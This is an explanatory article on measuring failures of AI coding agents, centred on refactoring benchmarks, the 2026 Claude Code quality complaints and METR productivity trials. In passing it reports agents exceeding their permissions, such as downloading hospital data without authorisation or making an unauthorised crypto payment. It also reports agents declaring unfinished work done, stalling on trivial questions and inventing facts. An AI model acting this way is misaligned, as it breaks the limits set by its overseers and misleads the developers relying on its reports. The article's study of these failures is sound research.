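# Measuring specific failures of AI coding agents, with refactoring as the main case

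## Coding agents, refactoring, and the difference between a general claim and a measured one

A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets it read, edit and run code over many steps. A developer asks for a change in ordinary English. The agent searches the codebase, edits files, runs the tests, reads any errors and tries again. At the end it delivers a patch, which is the set of changes it has made. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples.

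People disagree about whether such patches leave a codebase in good condition. Some argue from principle or from their own experience with agents, while others define a specific failure mode and count how often it occurs. Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour, is a good case for comparing the two approaches because a bad refactoring can leave a program working but make the next change harder.

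### What an evaluation tests

The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions and memory. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, a developer's complaint about these products, Lynch (2026) likens the model to a brain and the harness to a body, and uses "agent" for the body alone. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "agent" for the two working together. That sense suits testing better because a test result always comes from both the model and the harness.

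An agent's score depends heavily on which harness the model is paired with. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected public leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. The model passed 79.8% of the tasks with a harness named ForgeCode and 58.0% with Claude Code, the harness from the model's own maker. Some of that gap may come from teams tuning a harness to this particular test, but the model was the same throughout, so "Opus 4.6 scores 58%" is incomplete without the name of the harness.

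A task is one job with a defined starting point and standard of success. A grader is whatever decides whether a result passes. It can be a suite of automated tests, a rule that searches the code for a pattern, another language model acting as judge, or a person. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a fixed procedure for running an agent and scoring the result. A benchmark is an evaluation published for others to reuse.

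An agent's results also vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. So researchers report a rate with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. If an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, the interval for its failure rate is roughly 31% to 50%.

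### A small refactoring

Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CODETASTE*, a benchmark of refactoring tasks, describe refactorings as transformations that preserve a program's behaviour and improve its structure and maintainability. A common case is logic that a developer has written twice. Here a shop takes 10% off any order above 100, and the rule appears in two functions:

```python
# Before
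def invoice_total(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return round(total, 2)

def print_quote(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    print("Quote:", round(total, 2))
```

```python
# After
def discounted_total(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return round(total, 2)

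def invoice_total(prices):
    return discounted_total(prices)

def print_quote(prices):
    print("Quote:", discounted_total(prices))
```

The discount rule is now in one place. If the shop raises the threshold to 150, a developer can edit one line to update both the invoice and the quote. The two original functions still give the same results for any list of prices, as behaviour preservation requires.

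An agent can get even this wrong, in very different ways. It might type `>=` instead of `>` in the new function, so that an order of exactly 100 would cost 90. A test with that input would catch the mistake, but many test suites would not include one. Or the agent might add `discounted_total` and switch `invoice_total` over to it, but leave the old arithmetic in `print_quote`. Prices would still be correct and every test of them would pass, but the code would still have two copies of the rule, and anyone who later changed the threshold would have to know about both.

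### What public argument about AI is for

Public debate about AI is mostly about much more general questions than leftover arithmetic. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits on AI systems that build better AI systems. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

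*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb but businesses running many small custom models cannot. He also told CBS News that he thinks the fears are "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

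It would be unfair to fault either side for offering no failure rates. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside the signature that *Pacing the Frontier* "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. That is a real service. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did the same needs to know what people at those rivals think, and no benchmark supplies that. Sacks's reply does legitimate work too, since legislators ought to hear who would bear the cost of a rule before they write it. Both sides are also arguing about events that lie ahead, of which nobody has a sample to count. (Whether measurement could ever take over from argument of this kind is a separate question.)

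Problems start when people talk the same way about things that can now be counted. In August, Amodei told critics of regulation that its effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026). Similarly, whether coding agents do damage depends on what the damage consists of.

### From "AI agents wreck codebases" to a claim that could be false

Many developers would agree that "AI agents wreck codebases" and many would disagree, and both groups might be describing their own recent experience accurately. Even careful complaints tend to lack numbers. Lynch recalls that an early agent would "often declare tasks finished when work had barely begun". This describes the failure, but "often" could mean one time in three or one in thirty.

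To test the sentence, a researcher must first replace "AI agents" with a particular model in a particular harness. Gorinova and colleagues want every leaderboard entry to record the model, the harness version, the environment and the version of the task set. They also point out that the effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses for an answer, can change the quality of the output. The date matters too, because a failure rate measured on one agent may describe its successor badly. Thillen and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 75% on a refactoring benchmark proposed only two months before the model's release.

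Thillen and colleagues took 100 large refactorings that human developers had carried out in 87 open-source repositories and gave agents two descriptions of each. One was detailed, averaging about 1,900 characters, and the other named only an area to improve, in about 38 characters. The best score was 69.6% with the detailed descriptions and 7.9% when agents worked directly from the short ones. People who think agents refactor well and people who think they do it very badly could both cite this benchmark, and their disagreement would be about how much instruction a developer should have to give.

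"Wreck" is the hardest word to define. It might mean changed behaviour, leftover copies, bloated files, or a design the team can no longer follow. A researcher has to choose one of these and find a grader for it. Thillen and colleagues run each repository's own tests and use pattern rules to search for code that the refactoring should have removed or added. In the discount example, a rule that matched `total * 0.9` anywhere outside `discounted_total` would flag the forgotten copy in `print_quote`. A researcher can also measure the agent's actions instead of its code. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests checking whether an agent that has modified a build file runs the local validator before declaring the work complete, which has a yes-or-no answer for each run.

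Once researchers have defined damage, they can express how often it occurs as a fraction, and the denominator needs as much care as the numerator. The rate depends on whether they count attempts the agent abandoned as failures or exclude them.

The rate at which an agent leaves old copies behind is still hard to interpret without a comparison, because people leave them behind too. The comparison might be with experienced developers doing the same tasks, with last year's agent, or with the state of the code before anybody touched it. A team deciding whether to adopt an agent probably cares most about how it compares with developers, while a team deciding whether to upgrade cares about how it compares with the older agent.

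Put together, with invented numbers, the claim might come out like this:

> On 200 refactoring tasks from a random sample of a stated set of repositories, agent A (model, harness, settings and date given) leaves at least one old copy of moved logic in more than 20% of its patches, and does so more often than experienced developers on the same tasks.

The researcher can say in advance how this claim could turn out to be wrong. If the 95% confidence interval for the agent's rate fell entirely below 20%, the evidence would count against the claim. The claim would also fail if the developers left copies behind at least as often as the agent. An interval from 15% to 26% would not show whether the agent's rate was above or below 20%, and the researcher would have to report that.

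The measured claim leaves out much of the original one. The original was about AI agents in general, while the measured claim covers one agent in one month. The original was also about ruin, which builds up over many changes, whereas each of the 200 tasks starts separately from code that someone else has kept in order. Thillen and colleagues mention a project in which agents building a web browser made notable early progress, then effectively stalled, unable to keep extending the codebase they had written. Counting leftover copies in single patches could completely miss that sort of decline. "Wreck" also implies that the harm outweighs the work saved, which a failure rate doesn't measure. Someone who holds the original view can fairly reply that they never made the measured claim, and the useful response is to ask which other measurable claim comes closer to theirs.

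### Construct validity

Suppose somebody runs the study and finds old copies in 31% of the agent's patches. Whether that figure supports the claim that agents wreck codebases depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces its original formulation to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. A construct is a quantity, such as personality or code quality, that cannot be measured directly the way height can.

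*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarking as a series of steps. A benchmark's makers start with a phenomenon, choose tasks to represent it, score the tasks with a metric, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A fault at any step can undermine the claim. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Of the benchmark articles, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

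That review stops at 2024, before most of today's coding agents existed. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine benchmarks that AI companies had used to report on recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Eight had enough information to analyse. By the team's reading, only two of the eight came with an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure, and seven relied wholly or partly on a pass rate. One team member did that reading and inferred the missing labels, so the count of two involves some judgement. Berndt and colleagues object to inferring "software engineering capability" from a pass rate on certain tasks, but they do not call any of the benchmarks invalid.

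They also argue that a measurement needs little defence when people share the theory behind it and do not disagree about values. "Share of patches with a leftover copy" nearly meets those conditions, but "codebase damage" does not, because two maintainers with different priorities can disagree about the same patch. A score with a narrow name is easier to defend but supports fewer conclusions, and much of the skill in designing an evaluation lies in deciding how narrow to make it. Bean and colleagues advise measuring the parts of a broad phenomenon separately, which for refactoring would mean one score for changed behaviour, another for leftovers, and so on.

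A narrow measure can still count good work as failure. A developer may keep an old function on purpose because outside programs still call it, and a crude pattern rule would flag it as an error. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the task's written criteria, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. The 7.9% figure in the refactoring benchmark needs similar care, because Thillen and colleagues score agents partly on whether they make the same change as the human developer. An agent that chose a different but sensible refactoring would lose marks, so the remaining 92.1% does not measure how often agents damaged the code.

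### Kinds of evidence

Benchmarks are only one source of evidence about coding agents, and several of the things they miss show up elsewhere.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and user complaints | Has this failure ever happened, and what did it look like? |
| Self-reports by developers and agents | What do people believe an agent did for their work, and how does the agent describe its own? |
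| Controlled trials with developers | Does access to an agent change how long the work takes, or how well it turns out? |
| Benchmarks | How often does a named agent fail in a defined way on a fixed set of tasks? |
| Repeated-change experiments | Does the code get worse as an agent keeps building on its own earlier work? |
| Human review and public repositories | Would the people responsible for the code accept the patch, and what becomes of it afterwards? |

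## What single incidents and user complaints can show

Most developers judge coding agents by runs they watched themselves or heard about from colleagues. These anecdotes are often the earliest evidence of a new failure mode. They can record failures that no benchmark designer thought to test for. They can also include details that a pass rate leaves out, such as what the developer asked for and what the agent did just before it failed.

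Lynch's October 2026 essay is a good example of informed complaint, because Lynch uses several agents on real projects and describes particular episodes. In one, Lynch was adding passphrase protection to a file-sharing app, a change of about 1,500 lines. The harness, OpenCode, split the work into ten subtasks and did them one after another, although Lynch thought they could easily have run in parallel. In another, an agent left with a long task overnight stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a git branch (a separate line of changes in a project's history) and waited until morning for the answer.

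If OpenCode has no means of running subtasks in parallel, it will behave the same way every time, so one careful observation is nearly enough to establish this. The overnight stop, by contrast, probably depended on what the model happened to write in that run, so we can't tell from one night how often it happens.

### Proof that something can happen

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that agents never do something. OpenAI has published several such cases on a page it set up after the AI company Hugging Face was hacked in July 2026. By October 16 the page listed 19 incidents in which OpenAI's agents had misbehaved, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency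 wallet that its testers had not given it.

Nobody can calculate a rate from those 19 cases without knowing how many runs gave an agent a similar opportunity, including the uneventful ones. The count also depends on how hard OpenAI looks and when it publishes. Most of the 19 happened in May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. An earlier article, Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), covered the first reports under a new disclosure framework in mid-September. A plot of the cases by publication date would therefore show an autumn surge that mostly reflects OpenAI's reporting. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more of its training and evaluation runs, so the count could rise even if the agents improved.

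TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26. This figure doesn't give the number of incidents, because one incident might involve several organisations.

Published incidents are an even worse basis for comparing companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection made for a risk assessment, includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each company chooses to publish, and a company that published nothing would have a count of zero, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

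### How anecdotes mislead

People mostly post about sessions that went very badly or very well. Suppose developers run a million sessions a day and an agent destroys something important in one of every 100,000. That would be ten incidents a day, enough to convince forum readers that the agent is dangerous. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports a senior engineer's complaint alongside a hobbyist's success in using Claude to write low-level software that got unsupported Intel processors running on a motherboard. Neither example shows how well Claude handles ordinary tasks.

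Most complaints also lack a comparison. Lynch writes that an employee who sat idle for a whole shift over a superficial detail would quickly lose the job. That may be true, but human developers also stall while they wait for answers, and Lynch counts neither kind of delay. The essay's examples also come from a February 2025 agent, OpenCode, Claude Code, and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. That range suits an essay about a whole type of product, but it leaves readers unsure which faults remain in which version.

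Even users who know that something changed may blame the wrong part. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that people often report worse behaviour after upgrading a harness and attribute it to the model. To separate the two, the study ran 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code on 50 tasks with the same model. The success rate showed no statistically significant improvement, and some early releases did better than later ones. Fifty tasks are too few to detect small changes, but the result weakens the assumption that newer harnesses are better.

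The user's skill also affects the outcome. A developer who gives vague instructions may blame the agent for the result, and the refactoring benchmark of Thillen and colleagues showed how much instructions matter. Users can also wrongly blame themselves, as they did during the Claude Code trouble described below, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). Developers can even misjudge whether an agent has made them faster or slower.

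The same user can also judge agents differently at different times. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a senior engineer who had earlier described programmers' rapid move to agents, then wrote again to say that features built with Claude Code had crashed the company's product. The agent may have become worse, the work may have become harder, or the engineer may have been lucky at first.

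### Chance in small samples

Luck matters more than most people expect. Imagine that agent A succeeds on 70% of a developer's tasks and agent B on 60%. The developer tries each agent once and prefers whichever succeeds. If the two outcomes are independent, the possibilities are:

- B succeeds and A fails, so the worse agent looks better: 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%
- A succeeds and B fails, so the better agent looks better: 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%
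- Both succeed or both fail, so they tie: (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 54%

More than half the time, the developer learns nothing about which agent is better. When the trial shows a difference, the worse agent comes out ahead in 18 cases out of 46, or 39%. If thousands of developers did this and posted their conclusions, many would honestly recommend the worse agent. A researcher would need roughly 350 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting this ten-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the same task many times, as the programmer Dan Luu has done, also reduces the effect of luck.

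A run of successes can also mislead. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, so *n* runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/*n* at the usual 95% level. Twenty clean refactorings rule out a failure rate of 30%, but not one of 10%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

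The rule works only if the user would have noticed a failure. A developer who checked only the prices in the discount example could report hundreds of clean runs without knowing how often the agent leaves copies behind.

### The Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026

Still, in the spring of 2026 a company would have been wrong to discount complaints until its own tests confirmed them.

Users had begun to report that Claude Code was getting worse. By mid-April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described people trading examples and benchmark scores on several forums to work out what had changed. Many suspected that Anthropic was deliberately saving computing power. Another theory was that users had grown used to the agent and now noticed its flaws. Anthropic said it had changed the default level of reasoning but denied that this had anything to do with computing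 constraints. That change could not explain every complaint, since *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Microsoft research manager who had set the effort to maximum and still found the agent "extremely sloppy". Some users told Fortune (2026) that the company's response had left them feeling "gaslit".

Some of the evidence offered at the time was bad. BridgeBench announced that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on its benchmark had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to BeInCrypto, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier test had used six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks common to both, accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

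#### Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files

Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, made a much more detailed case on GitHub. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" and attached an analysis of months of logs. An engineer posting as benvanik (2026) published a report with the same counts, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote the report from that engineer's logs. It covers 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1 and 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading or editing a file.

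| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These counts let other people check the complaint that "Claude has become careless" against their own logs. The changes are also far too large to attribute to chance, which isn't true of every log study. *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026) made 529 comparisons between two Claude models over 2,837 tasks, and only 21 differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

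The cause of the changes is harder to establish, because a log from one engineer has no control group. Laurenzo described the work environment as "very consistent", but according to the report, its user ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. The codebase had also changed, and one commenter in *Issue*, a discussion of the complaint on the programmers' forum Hacker News, suggested that the agents had written so much code so quickly that the project had become hard to work on. The logs cannot distinguish the effects of more simultaneous sessions or a harder codebase from those of a worse agent.

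*Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of developers' activity logs, used a comparison group to find a difference that data on AI users alone would have missed. Debugging fell significantly among developers who did not use AI, but showed no trend over the same period among those who did. For Claude Code, a useful control would have been to run a set of saved tasks every week on both the current release and an old one.

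The engineer wrote a script that searched the agent's closing messages for phrases such as "should I continue" and "known limitation", and forced the agent to keep working when it found one. The script triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. This count is probably the weakest number in the report, although it sounds the most damning. The engineer added each phrase in response to an incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not exist yet. The script also triggers on the word "pre-existing", on the principle that the agent must have caused any failure it finds, so an agent that correctly identified an old bug would set it off. The report's totals also disagree, since its categories add up to 149 and its daily counts to 176.

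Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, also objected in the same thread that the harness had stopped showing the model's reasoning to users, so its absence from local logs did not mean that the model had stopped reasoning. This was a fair point about March, but the report had estimated that reasoning was already about 67% shorter by late February, before the harness began hiding it. Cherny's reply offered a possible cause for the earlier drop, Anthropic's February 9 launch of Opus 4.6 with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason.

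#### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three separate changes, all in the harness. The underlying model had stayed the same.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect on users | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 – April 7 | The agent seemed less intelligent | Internal tests showed only a slight loss, in return for much shorter waits |
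| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had sat idle for over an hour | March 26 – April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
| An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final reply | April 16 – April 20 | Worse code | Weeks of testing on a narrower set of evaluations showed no drop |

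The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code initially reproduced the problems.

The bug is the clearest example of an evaluation missing a problem that users could see. It got past human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic calls resumed sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he wrote *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and he estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A benchmark that runs each task straight through would never trigger the bug. This may help explain why an outside tracker cited by a commenter on April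 6, when the first two faults were both active, showed no problem. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes the tracker as a daily run on a fixed set of coding tasks.

An ordinary benchmark could have detected the third fault. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model, and measured the effect of each. It used a broader set of evaluations than it had before release, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Differences of that size are easy to miss. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and found that the score from a single pass through a benchmark could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass was chosen. It calculated that detecting a two-point gain on 500 tasks takes about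 nine full passes, a result that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or runs behind its 3% figure.

Users were right that something had gone wrong, but this doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's analysis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* makes the same point, and the dates support it. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes, and the third change came after the logs ended. The early fall fits the arrival of Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking better, but Anthropic lists neither among the faults. Logs that continued into May could have shown whether the agent read more again after Anthropic's fixes.

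Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually after a trial period. Its code-review tool will also get access to more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic tried this on the changes that had introduced the bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. These remedies should catch more faults of the second and third kinds. The first fault was partly a misjudgement of how much users would mind a small loss that the tests had shown.

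### When an anecdote should prompt a measurement

Anthropic said that users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples had made the fixes possible. Such examples had also helped earlier, when Cherny, posting as bcherny, read five session transcripts from a user. The effort setting had been high throughout, which ruled out the explanation Anthropic had been giving publicly. The agent had invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning, so Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One user then reported a huge improvement, but another got the same poor results.

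A complaint is worth measuring once it is specific enough for others to look for the same thing, such as "it edits files it hasn't read" rather than "Claude feels dumb." Similar reports from people who haven't read each other's posts add weight, particularly if they begin soon after a known change. Once a complaint spreads, new reports are no longer independent. In the Hacker News thread, for example, one user searched old sessions for the script's phrases after reading the list, and found quite a few.

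The harm a failure does also affects how much evidence a team needs before testing for it. If an agent deletes a production database, one credible report is reason enough to test, because even one failure in 1,000 runs could be unacceptable. Ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 clean runs by the 3/*n* rule. A leftover copy of a function does much less harm, but a team can search its recent patches for copies with little effort, so a modest suspicion is enough to justify the search.

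Investigating a failure requires a record of the conditions in which it happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what companies should keep on record for investigators. Ordinary users often have no such records. According to the session analysis, Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days by default, and the engineer had lost the logs from most of January, when the agent was supposedly at its best.

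A fault investigated by the programmer Armin Ronacher shows how much those conditions can matter. Claude Opus 4.8 would write a correct file edit and then add nonsense to the end of the command, making it invalid. Fresh requests to edit a file never reproduced the fault, so a benchmark made up of them would have missed it. The fault appeared only when Ronacher continued sessions from another user's transcripts, where the model failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and enforcing a strict format for commands eliminated the fault in Ronacher's runs.

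## What developers and agents report, compared with clocks and logs

Most evidence about AI and developers' productivity comes from asking the developers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, cites a systematic review which found that studies measured productivity mainly through satisfaction surveys. Agents also report on their own work, in the message they write when they finish a task. Researchers can check developers' reports by timing their work with and without AI, and agents' reports by comparing them with the harness's log of what the agent did.

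### The newest measured speed-up

The newest timed comparison is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

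The outcome is the script's running time, so the figure doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. But every participant had an AI model and did the same task, so the pilot can't show how much AI speeds developers up. METR's latest randomised estimates of that speedup come from a trial it began in August 2025, and METR considers them unreliable and probably too low. The explanation starts with the previous trial.

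### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers for METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

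The team measured the proportional change in time:

> change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative result means AI saved time. The team estimated the result with a regression that adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
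| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but the measured average works out to 119 minutes.

The coin flip kept developers from saving AI for easy tasks, which would have made it look fast because the tasks were short. Chance could still have made the AI tasks easier or harder, but the interval allows for that. Each task had its own flip, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether AI users are better or worse developers than everyone else. The developers defined each task before the flip, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into three pull requests. Earlier field studies found increases of 14% to 51% in lines, commits or pull requests, but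 all these counts can rise without more work getting done.

Task times in this trial came mostly from the developers' own records, so the trial compares one kind of self-report with another. The developers also typically recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of the recordings by hand. A developer can log two hours of work from memory, but saying that AI saved 20% requires imagining the same work without AI, and the developers got that estimate wrong.

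The slowdown itself is weak evidence about today's agents. The tools date from February to June 2025, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. They were working in mature projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions, where an expert's own knowledge helps a lot. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, found evidence that five contributed, and warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

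The evidence for a gap between belief and measurement is stronger than the evidence for a slowdown. Even at the favourable end of the interval, where tasks took 2% longer with AI, the developers' average belief would be off by 22 percentage points. Still, only 16 people took part, and METR knows of no other study that has collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same developers on the same measure.

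### Why METR distrusts its later estimates

The follow-up had 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

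By then many developers relied on agents, and more of them declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and saves 10% on the others, so the true saving is 30%. If the developer withholds from the trial the five tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving will be 10%. Random assignment can't correct this because it applies only to tasks that enter the trial.

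METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. Some people worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long the original task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, work without AI would look faster than it was.

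METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. The raw estimates moved in that direction, and the missing developers and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most. METR also relied on conversations with participants, although its first trial had found developers' judgement of AI's effect on their speed unreliable. The refusals are better evidence than the conversations, because people were turning down paid work. But they mainly show that developers prefer working with AI, which could be true even if it saved them no time. METR calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of any increase.

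A US export-control directive cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026, including any who would have refused to give it up for a study. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension to compare changes in merge rate, the share of pull requests that projects accept, between Fable 5 users and developers who had never used it. The comparison assumes that merge rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The conclusion in the title doesn't contradict METR's 1.8-times speed-up, because a developer can finish a patch sooner without making it any more likely to be merged. Users could still switch to weaker models during the suspension, so the study didn't test working without AI.

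### Feeling faster and getting more done

The gains people report in surveys are much larger than those measured in the trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median reported speedup was threefold, while the median increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to two times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-priority jobs quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly have needed one.

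Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

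Software companies' records suggest that developers can be right about their own speed and still wrong about how much it increases output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work logs from 718 firms and found that agents raised coding productivity. But reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so the gains did not fully carry over to the firms' output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which coding activity rose by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

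The same distinction matters when AI companies estimate their own progress. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026, but in April the company described the acceleration of its overall progress as "well short" of a doubling. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, notes that the two quantities differ because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula in which, with computing power held constant, the pace of progress rises as researchers' output to the power 0.55. Under this formula, a true fourfold gain in output would make progress about 2.1 times as fast, which is too high to fit the company's description. Kwa's own central estimate is that coding agents raise output about 2.5 times, which would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast and fits better.

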